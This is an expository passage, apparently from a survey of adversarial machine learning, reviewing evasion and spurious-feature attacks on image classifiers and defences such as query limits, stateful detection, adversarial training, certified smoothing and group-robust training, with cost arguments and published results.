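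An outsider who can't see alerts can't search for spurious features by trial and error. They could still guess what ordinary traffic looks like and imitate it, as a spammer without feedback chooses words from public text.

### The cost argument

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should include costs. An attack is likely if it offers the attacker a large benefit at low cost, and the risk to the defender depends on this likelihood and on the damage the attack would do. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asks why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

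Attackers often have an easier way to reach their goal than an adversarial attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) discusses a proposed attack that alters a medical scan so that a model gives the wrong cancer diagnosis. Someone able to change the scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes an attack on software that detects hospital staff snooping in patients' files. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has the detector's weights. To get the weights, they would probably need help from the hospital's IT staff, and with that help they could bypass the detector entirely.

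Raff and colleagues use a simple model to work out when attacks are common enough to justify a more robust classifier that makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the accuracy of the normal classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. Assume that every attack fools the normal classifier, while the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training costs are ignored, the two classifiers are equally good when

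z = A · p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If each successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. A bank may therefore have good reason to worry about rare attacks, and it needs to know how much damage they do, as well as how often they occur, before deciding how to respond.

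### Why so few incidents are on record

Public records document few attacks of either kind. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had described as real-world or practical attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. Three were academic demonstrations. In three more, including the Cylance case, outsiders found a weakness and reported it. One was a dispute in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, and only one was a crime for profit.

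Fraudsters in China obtained photographs of other people and used an app to turn them into moving, lifelike faces. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the fraudsters used a modified phone that bypassed the camera and fed these images straight to a facial recognition system. The system accepted the false identities, and the fraudsters used them to issue fake tax invoices and obtained $77 million. They seem to have been able to try as often as they liked. In this evasion attack, the fraudsters imitated the responsive human face that the system was checking for, so they didn't need a faint perturbation or an irrelevant logo.

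The other cases that Eykholt and colleagues discuss also depended on a leak or on freely available queries. For example, the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a surrogate model on the scores, and used the surrogate to design messages that got past the filter.

The small number of incidents has several possible explanations. Attacks may be rare because few systems give outsiders enough access, as Grosse and colleagues suggest. But a successful evasion may also go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice may not know how the attacker did it. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms, so their eight cases are weak evidence of how common simple tricks are.

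Attackers now favor simple tricks, but that may change. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models now, but they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the "lowest-effort attack vector" as companies improve their ordinary security. They think governments and banks already need to prepare, because their attackers have more resources or more to gain.

### Whether AI agents make skill cheaper

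AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also change these costs. Reports on ordinary cyberattacks in late 2026 give some idea of how. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

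The attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software designed for testing an organisation's defences. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Earlier that month, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had also said that the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) shows that the agency nevertheless considers the change serious.

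These reports cover break-ins to computer systems and contain no information on whether anyone has used agents to fool classifiers. If the same pattern holds for attacks on classifiers, agents will first make existing tricks easier to carry out at scale, for example by producing thousands of phishing pages with different croppings and misspellings. They could also do the kind of work that took the contest winners so much time and expertise, and run published code for transfer attacks or artefact searches. Attackers' skill would then matter less for both perturbation and correlation attacks, but their access and data would still matter.

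Like a person, an agent can't see a hidden detector's output unless it breaks into the system. Raff and colleagues think attackers are most likely to get a company's weights through an ordinary security breach. Few outsiders have white-box access now, but more attackers could get it if agents make such breaches more common.

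## Defences that limit access and queries

A company can make attacks harder without retraining its model by restricting what outsiders see or how often they can query it. It can keep the weights secret, return labels instead of scores, add randomness to the scores, limit the number of queries, or watch for runs of similar queries. These measures make the model's errors harder to find but do not remove them, so how much they help depends on whether the attacker has to search for errors on the company's own system.

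### Why hiding the gradient is not enough

Some researchers have tried to hide the gradient even from attackers who hold the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their developers claimed could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker no useful direction to follow. In some, a step such as rounding made the gradient zero or wrong. Others made random choices on every run, so each gradient differed from the last. Others chained so many computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

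The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows why hiding the gradient fails. If its developer rounds the score to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to one input no longer moves the rounded score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the weights are still +0.01 and −0.01, and changing every input by 0.02 still takes the score from 1 to −1, so the attacker only needs to find that change without using the gradient of the rounded score.

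Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients, and partly defeated the other, within the perturbation budgets their developers had chosen. Used on their own, four of these defences had 0% accuracy under attack, and two more had 5% and 9%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients had trained their models on adversarial examples, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

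The researchers also listed signs that a gradient is misleading, such as an attack that ignores the gradient beating one that uses it, or an attack failing to reach 100% success however large its budget. Carlini found such signs in SABRE, a defence that a top security conference accepted in 2024. Its developers reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image solid grey. In another of their tests, the model was more accurate under attack than without one. They released four versions of the code, and Carlini defeated each by changing about one line, which left the CIFAR-10 model with at most 4% accuracy.

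### Secret weights and missing scores

Keeping the weights on a company's own servers also hides the gradient, and does so more effectively because an outsider can't edit the code to recover it. A perturbation attacker then has to query the model repeatedly or rely on a surrogate. Secrecy protects less if the company has only retrained a public model. It hardly affects a search for artefacts, which needs only the model's answers.

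Returning labels without scores makes it harder for a perturbation attacker to see whether a change is helping. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 74 queries per picture against an undefended ImageNet classifier. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports 20,000 to 35,000 queries for two label-only attacks. The settings differ, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that. Withholding scores also disadvantages honest users, since a doctor may need to know whether a model's confidence is 51% or 99%. It does not hinder an attacker searching for artefacts, because that search needs only labels.

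### Adding randomness to the scores

Random logit scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, is a compromise between publishing scores and withholding them. Logits are a classifier's raw scores before it converts them into confidences. For every query, the defence multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number m. If two classes have confidences p₁ and p₂, the reported confidences p₁′ and p₂′ satisfy

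p₁′/p₂′ = (p₁/p₂)ᵐ.

The label never changes, because the class with the higher confidence stays ahead whatever m is. Suppose a two-class model is 73% confident that a picture shows a car. Its output will be 62% if m is 0.5, 88% if m is 2 and over 99.99% if m is 10. An attacker whose noise has lowered the true confidence from 73% to 71% can't detect that drop among such large swings.

With m drawn between 0.5 and 1,000, the success rate of the Square Attack fell from 100% to 22–49% on four classifiers. On the ImageNet classifier, the remaining successes took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that the attack's first random patterns were enough to fool the model on those pictures. The defence was weaker against NES, which averages over many noise patterns and still succeeded on 47–80% of pictures. Doubling the perturbation budget to 0.1 raised the Square Attack's success rate to 67–87%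 on the three classifiers tested at that budget.

An attacker who knows about the defence can submit each image several times and average the answers to cancel some of the randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack's success rate rose from 36–40% without repeats to 43–55% with 10 repeats and 72–74% with 100, depending on the range of m. With 100 repeats, a successful attack took about 2,000 queries on average, against 115 on the undefended model. The defence therefore mostly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Adapting the attack made an even bigger difference against AAA, an older defence that distorts scores by a fixed rule, where an attack designed for it raised the success rate from 46% to 81%.

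Random scaling also makes the confidences less trustworthy for everyone. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to about 4.5%. The defence doesn't work against attacks that use only labels, as the researchers acknowledge, and these would include an artefact search.

### Limits on the number of queries

If a service limits each account to 100 queries a day, a label-only perturbation attack that needs 20,000 queries would take one account 200 days, and the attacker would have to start again for the next picture. The full search of 87,000 artefacts, with 30 pictures each, would take about 71 years, but the attacker would only have to do it once. Testing 100 artefacts already found on another model, again with 30 pictures each, would take 30 days.

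These figures assume the attacker has one account. With 200 accounts, the perturbation attack takes a day. Fees are not much of an obstacle either. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A perturbation search submits many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers seldom do. A stateful detector records past queries and looks for this pattern. The first such detector, from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), kept a separate record for each account and banned accounts that sent too many similar pictures. Feng and colleagues later found that ordinary attacks could get past it by switching accounts. These attacks succeeded in 98–100% of attempts and needed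 between 2 and 21 accounts, depending on the attack.

Blacklight, the detector that later studies most often test, keeps one record for all users. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe how it processes each picture:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that faint noise mostly disappears.
2. It lays out all the values in one long row and computes a hash, a short code, for every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large photographs). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping runs.
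3. It keeps the 50 hashes with the highest numerical values as the picture's fingerprint. The hashes depend on a secret random number, so an attacker can't predict which runs they will come from.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries, and rejects the picture if more than a set share of the hashes match, by default half.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two versions of a picture usually have nearly the same fingerprint. Fingerprints also save time, because comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million stored ones took 23 minutes in testing.

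In the original tests, Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded even when the attacker continued after detection. The system clears its record about once a day to save space. Its developers estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

### Later tests of stateful detectors

Blacklight's developers had also tested it against attackers who tried to avoid detection, and it performed well. Feng and colleagues found a more effective way to adapt, based on their observation that every rejection reveals information about what the detector treats as similar. Using this information raised attack success rates against four detectors, including Blacklight, from close to 0% to almost 100%. The attacker didn't need to know which detector was in use, or whether there was one at all. Evading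 detection added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of attacking each picture.

A defender could respond by lowering the similarity at which pictures count as suspicious. In tests with Blacklight, this raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A service with a million honest queries a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

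Feng and colleagues' attack reportedly never succeeded against three newer detectors. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Against one detector, GWAD, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on over 99% of pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.05. With the same budget, attacks on another, QPA, succeeded on 67.5% of pictures after several attempts on each.

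AdvQDet was the strongest detector. A new attack succeeded on 21% of pictures at the first attempt and 39% after ten, using the noise budget from the detector's original tests. With a budget of 0.09 and 22 attempts, it succeeded on 75.5%. Repeated attempts are realistic if the detector regularly clears its record, but the larger budget makes the noise easier to see. Randomly cropping each picture before classifying it cut the success rate from 75.5% to 49%. AdvQDet also wrongly flagged honest users whose pictures look alike. On German traffic signs, it flagged 91% of the pictures of one speed-limit sign, or 32% when it required a closer match.

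Lee and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms. Their detector first looks for images that share parts, then checks whether the model's score for the original class drifts over successive queries, as expected when an attacker is learning from the answers. The defender can check this even if customers see only labels. Stills from a fixed camera look alike, but their scores did not drift, so the detector flagged none of the 100 sequences of stills in one test. Blacklight, using its ImageNet settings, flagged 96.

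The same paper reports that two attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method never succeeded against the new detector's first stage. This is weak evidence of security, because the test used only 20 pictures from each dataset. The attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the versions in the newer test were probably less effective.

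### Would a detector notice an artefact search?

Nobody seems to have run an artefact search against one of these detectors, so one can only infer the likely result from how they work. If an attacker pastes one logo onto 30 different photographs, and the logo covers a tenth of each, at most about a tenth of the runs of pixels will match from one query to the next. That is about 5 of Blacklight's 50 hashes, well below the 25 matches needed to reject a query.

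Two copies of a photograph with different logos share at least three-quarters of their runs, so around 38 hashes would match. The search by Qraitem and colleagues tried every candidate logo on the same small set of photographs. Once each photograph had appeared, Blacklight would probably detect the reused photographs, rather than the reused logo, and reject nearly every later query.

However, an attacker looking for artefacts can use other photographs, because a good artefact has to work on many pictures. The full search would need 2.6 million different photographs to avoid repeats, but testing a shortlist of 100 artefacts would need only 3,000. A perturbation attacker has less freedom, because the search has to improve one particular picture.

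Lee and colleagues' detector might do better at first, because it counts two pictures as similar if any part of one closely matches any part of the other. The same logo on two photographs would count as a match, although the detector samples only some parts and could miss it. Its second check would probably not flag the attacker, because an artefact search works through a fixed list without using earlier answers to design the next query. The scores should therefore show little drift unless the order of the photographs creates a pattern. Rejecting repeated logos outright would also reject every customer who submits watermarked pictures from the same photo agency.

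### Attacks prepared elsewhere

The measures differ in how much they hinder a search on the target:

| Measure | Search for a perturbation | Search for an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Removes the exact gradient | Little effect |
| Labels only | Needs many more queries | No effect |
| Random scores | Needs more queries, unless it uses only labels | No effect |
| Rate limits | Adds a cost for every picture | Adds a cost once per artefact |
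| Stateful detection | Stops simple attacks, but not all adapted ones | Probably notices reused photographs (untested) |

Defences that limit access and queries do not stop an attack prepared elsewhere. A perturbation made on open models, or a logo found in public web images, can reach the target as a single query with no similar query before it. In 2026, perturbations fooled commercial chatbots even though their weights were secret. In 2005, a spammer with only public word lists could get half of the blocked messages past a filter without testing any.

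Researchers working on stateful detectors acknowledge this limit. The 2019 paper proposed combining its detector with a defence against transfer, and Feng and colleagues treat transfer as a separate problem. According to Ali and colleagues, nobody has systematically tested how well the detectors resist transferred attacks. In one of their tests, 4.5% of pictures fooled the classifier on the first query, which they count as the classifier's failure, not the detector's.

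Detection can still interfere with an attacker's preparation if they build a surrogate from the target's answers. Some methods for copying a model also send many similar queries, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes detectors designed to catch them. An attacker who downloads a surrogate avoids these detectors as well.

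### How much an evaluator should know

Researchers usually test defences under Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows only a key to stay secret. The multiplier m in random logit scaling and the secret number in Blacklight's hashes are both something like a key. Athalye and colleagues likewise gave their attacker the model and the defence, but not the random numbers drawn during a run.

A model's weights work poorly as a secret key. Changing a leaked password takes a minute, but replacing leaked weights requires retraining, and the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses. A good key also can't be approximated from public information, whereas an attacker can train a surrogate on similar data and use it to find many of the inputs that fool the target. Strict testing is also necessary because an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defence that survives a few weak attacks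 may fail against the next. SABRE's developers told Carlini that they intended it to resist only the attacks in their paper, which is of little use against an attacker who can choose a different one.

The main objection to this standard is that it ignores weaker attackers, who are far more common. Li and colleagues argue that query attacks are more realistic because they don't require a leaked model, a compromised server or a malicious insider. The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports this, since few respondents reported that outsiders had white-box access. A company also couldn't use a white-box test to measure how well Blacklight works, because an attacker with the weights can search privately without sending queries through the detector.

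The objection is partly right, because a measure that makes an attack require 20 times the resources may be worth having even if a determined attacker can supply them. But it justifies testing against an attacker who lacks the weights, not one who is unaware of the defence. Attackers with only query access defeated Blacklight once they adapted to its rejections. A fair test of an access restriction therefore gives attackers the access the defence allows and no more, lets them adapt, and reports the resources the attack requires as well as how often it works.

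For correlation attacks, the closest equivalent to a white-box test is one by an evaluator who has the training data and can query the model freely. This evaluator can count how often a source tag appears with each label, paste the tag onto other pictures and see whether the model's answer changes. The weights are less useful here because they let the evaluator compute the gradient for any image but don't list the tags and logos that happened to accompany each class. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, so it suits this case better than the usual definition.

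Many companies can't run such a test because they start from someone else's model and may never have seen its training data. Even with a complete training set, the test isn't exhaustive, because the evaluator can only count features they have thought of or found with a search. A perturbation budget defines which changes a model must withstand, but there is no comparable limit on what someone might paste onto a picture. An evaluator who finds no working artefact therefore hasn't shown that none exists.

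## Defences that change what the model learns

Developers can train a model to make fewer errors instead of making its errors harder to find. If the second half of premise 3 is right, they need different training for perturbations and for spurious-correlation attacks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training first replaces each example with the most harmful version an attacker could make within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

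minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

For the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the developer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images against the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images, which keep their correct labels, and the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. With three attack steps per image, this takes about four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

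The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows the effect on a model. If its total is +1 for cars and −1 for other pictures, each input differs between the two classes by only 0.02 on average. An attacker with ε = 0.02 can shift every input by the full difference, so under attack these inputs point to the wrong class. The model does best to give them no weight and rely on features that differ more between the classes, such as the outline of the car. With ε = 0.005, the attacker could cancel only half of the evidence, so the inputs would still be useful.

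The best results in the 2026 tables of *RobustBench* come from models published in 2023 and 2024:

| Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, since ordinary models score 0% under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But even the best ImageNet model gets about two in five pictures wrong when an attack changes pixel values by at most four brightness steps.

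Adversarial training does not reliably help against changes outside the perturbation budget used in training, although it does help on average across many kinds of corruption. *RobustBench* demonstrates this on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, where an ordinary model scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained models scored between 22% and 39%.

### What it costs in ordinary accuracy

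The table compares each robust model only with itself, so it doesn't show how much the training reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this by comparing 186 robust models from the benchmark with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. The average gap on ImageNet was 8.5 points. Compared with the best ordinary model of any architecture, the robust models were 8 to 29 points less accurate, but this partly reflects differences in architecture.

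These figures make it possible to refine the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that a robust classifier is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. On ImageNet, Bunzel's robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. The matching ordinary models averaged about 81.6%, and their accuracy under attack would be close to zero. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the two kinds of model make equally many errors when

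8.5 · (1 − p) = 46.7 · p,

which gives p ≈ 15%. If an error on an attacked picture costs ten times as much as any other error, the break-even share falls to about 1.8%. Few services are likely to face attacks on 15% of their inputs, so for most of them adversarial training is worthwhile only if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

### Certified smoothing

Testing a model against known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may lower the score. Bunzel lists a CIFAR-10 model called MeanSparse at 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks in *RobustBench*. *RobustBench* reports the lowest accuracy known for each model, which for MeanSparse is 73.1%. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the model's answer.

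The best-known method, randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise of strength σ to each.
2. Classify all the copies and return the class that wins the most votes.
3. From the votes, estimate the probability p that a noisy copy receives the winning class. No change with an ℓ2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

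With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed size is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. The proof holds even against an attacker who has the weights. Because p is estimated from a sample of votes, the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

A change of size 0.58 is very small for a photograph. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, and changing all of them by less than half a brightness step reaches that limit. Turning one white pixel black has a size of about 1.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the smallest logo. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If a classifier labels a picture of a Ferrari with a source tag as a horse, smoothing can certify that faint noise will not change that answer.

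### Balancing the data

Defences against spurious features usually start by dividing the data into groups, each a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "land bird over water". The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset researchers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In 95% of its training pictures, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures but wrong on every land bird over water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In this example it would be 0%.

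Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which the majority groups dominate. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason a model may memorise a correlation that is absent or reversed in the minority groups.

The most direct remedy is to change the data. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the logo appeared on 90 of the 1,000 pictures of class A and on 10 of the other 9,000, and pasting it onto a picture raised the log-odds of class A by about 4.5. If the developer erases the logo from 89 of the 90, it appears on about 0.1% of the pictures both in class A and in the other classes, and pasting it has almost no effect. Adding the logo to another 800 pictures from the other classes would work equally well, because it would then appear on 9% of the pictures in each group.

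To do this, the developer needs to know which pictures carry the logo. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that such group labels are often unknown or hard to obtain, and describes balancing the classes alone as a surprisingly effective substitute. But balancing would not remove the link in the logo example. With as many pictures of class A as of everything else, the logo would still be 81 times as common in class A, and pasting it onto a picture would raise the log-odds of class A by just as much.

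### Training for the worst group

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the goal of training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang introduced in 2019, solves

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

Suppose the average loss on Waterbirds is 0.1 in the majority groups and 1.5 in the minority groups, which make up 5% of the training data. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.17, which gives little weight to the minority groups. Group DRO instead aims to reduce the minority groups' loss of 1.5. It remains a standard baseline for newer methods, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

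Adversarial training and group DRO are both min-max problems, but they guard against different worst cases. Adversarial training takes the maximum over all small changes to each picture, while group DRO takes it over a short list of groups and leaves the pictures unchanged. Neither maximum includes the other, so solving one problem is not guaranteed to help with the other.

### Retraining the last layer

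Another method needs less computation because it retrains only the last layer of the network. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to choose a class. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that ordinary training usually learns the core features even when the model relies mostly on spurious ones. If so, the developer can keep the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set of pictures with balanced groups.

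The small set still needs group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes a version, EVaLS, that doesn't need them. It selects pictures for retraining by the model's loss on them, since a high loss may indicate that a spurious feature skewed its prediction. To choose among the resulting models, it sorts other pictures into artificial environments with different mixes of groups and compares each model's accuracy in its worst environment.

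### When the feature is unknown, or there are several

All these methods depend on someone identifying the feature, or on the model's errors revealing it. The errors can't reveal it if a group is missing from the data, a case that *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls perfect spurious correlation. If every land bird in the data is over land, the background never misleads the model during training. Group DRO then has no minority group to protect, and there are no pictures of land birds over water to balance the dataset.

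Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported this in their 2023 paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma: Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others*. Suppose 95% of water birds appear over water and 90% carry a certain photographer's tag, while land birds have neither. A model may ignore the tag at first because the background predicts the label better. Once the developer balances the backgrounds, the tag is the best shortcut left. Because the groups are defined by background alone, worst-group accuracy can then rise even as the model becomes easier to attack with the tag.

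### Naming the artefact in the prompt

Vision-language models allow a defence that needs no retraining. If someone has written "cat" on a photograph of a dog, the defender can give CLIP the description "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". It accounts for both the animal and the word, so the model no longer has to choose between them.

Qraitem and colleagues extended this method to logos. Text-recognition software reads any words in the picture, another model detects logos and other graphics, and the system adds a description of them all to the prompt. LLaVA can write text, so it instead describes any artefacts itself before it answers.

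The method lowered success rates by up to 15%, so an attack that had worked on 90% of pictures would still work on at least three-quarters of them. It helped least against graphics without text, which are hard to describe, although artefacts made of text remained the most successful. Even 15% may overstate the protection against an attacker who can query the defended model, since they could repeat the search and keep the artefacts that still work.

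### More data, better data and larger models

Larger models and datasets reduce these weaknesses but have not eliminated them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the pictures in six ways, including random changes, coloured geometric masks and changes of artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points. By their formula, increasing the data about 18,000 times, from the smallest dataset to the largest, lowers the rate only from 36% to 23%. Even this may overstate the effect of data, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by about 13 points.

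The choice of training data mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two models trained on about 155 times as much web data were nearly as robust, while most CLIP models were less robust than the size of their datasets would suggest.

These attacks were visible and not tailored to a particular model, so the results don't show how well the models would withstand optimised perturbations or carefully chosen logos. The evidence on logos is less encouraging, as stricter curation hardly reduced the success of Qraitem and colleagues' artefacts. Larger image encoders were also easier to fool with text, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* describes earlier research in which widening a ResNet-18 lowered its worst-group accuracy. Scale can therefore make a model more robust to general image damage while making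 it more vulnerable to a particular shortcut.

### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. If perturbations exploit correlations in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, one might expect it to reduce that reliance.

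They began with a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features. The core features determine the correct answer, and the spurious ones are merely correlated with them. For a model with weights θ and an attacker with budget ε under the ℓp norm, they proved that the average squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here σ² is the ordinary average squared error, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ is about 0.36. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to σ². Otherwise the attack adds a penalty that grows with ‖θ‖_q, the size of the weights. How this size is measured depends on the norm that limits the attacker. It is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attacker, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an ℓ2 attacker, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker.

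Take one core feature and one spurious feature that is an exact copy of it in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its ordinary predictions will be the same. The penalty differs:

| Attacker | Size of the weights, core feature only | Size of the weights, both features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, with the spurious feature on three times the scale | 1 | 0.67 |

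Using the spurious feature as well as the core one helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers because it forces them to divide their budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so dividing the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature varies over a larger range than the core one. With three times the range, the spurious feature needs only a third of the weight to contribute as much, and a change of ε does a third of the damage. This is plausible for pictures of birds, where the background, such as sea or sand, may vary much more than the shape of the beak.

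Simulations with two core and three spurious features agreed with this analysis. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets shifted more weight onto the spurious features, while larger ℓ∞ budgets did so only when those features had a larger scale. When Moayeri and colleagues then disrupted the correlations in the test data, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

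The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue. An object's colour, for example, can't be separated from the object.

### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two architectures, two norms and five budgets for each norm. They used five datasets to measure how much the models relied on backgrounds and other spurious features:

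- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their ordinary accuracy on it than standard models did. On pictures with noise or blur, which damage the object and the background alike, the share was about the same for both.
- RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M mark which parts of a picture belong to the object or to other core features, so researchers can add noise to those parts or to the rest. As the ℓ2 budget used in training rose, models became less sensitive to the core parts relative to the rest. With ℓ∞ training, this happened on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M.
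- ImageNet-9 is the collection with exchanged backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues created. Switching from backgrounds of the object's own class to random ones cost more accuracy in nine of the ten ℓ2 models than in the standard ones, and in five of the ten ℓ∞ models.
- On Waterbirds, the gap between majority and minority groups was larger than in the standard models for all ten ℓ2 models and for six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

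One ResNet-50 trained with a large ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the ImageNet-9 backgrounds became random, against 9.7% for the standard version. But its accuracy on ImageNet was also much lower, at 56% instead of 76%. A model that recognises objects less well, for whatever reason, may rely on the background more. ObjectNet has a similar problem, because it changes the angle of the object as well as the background.

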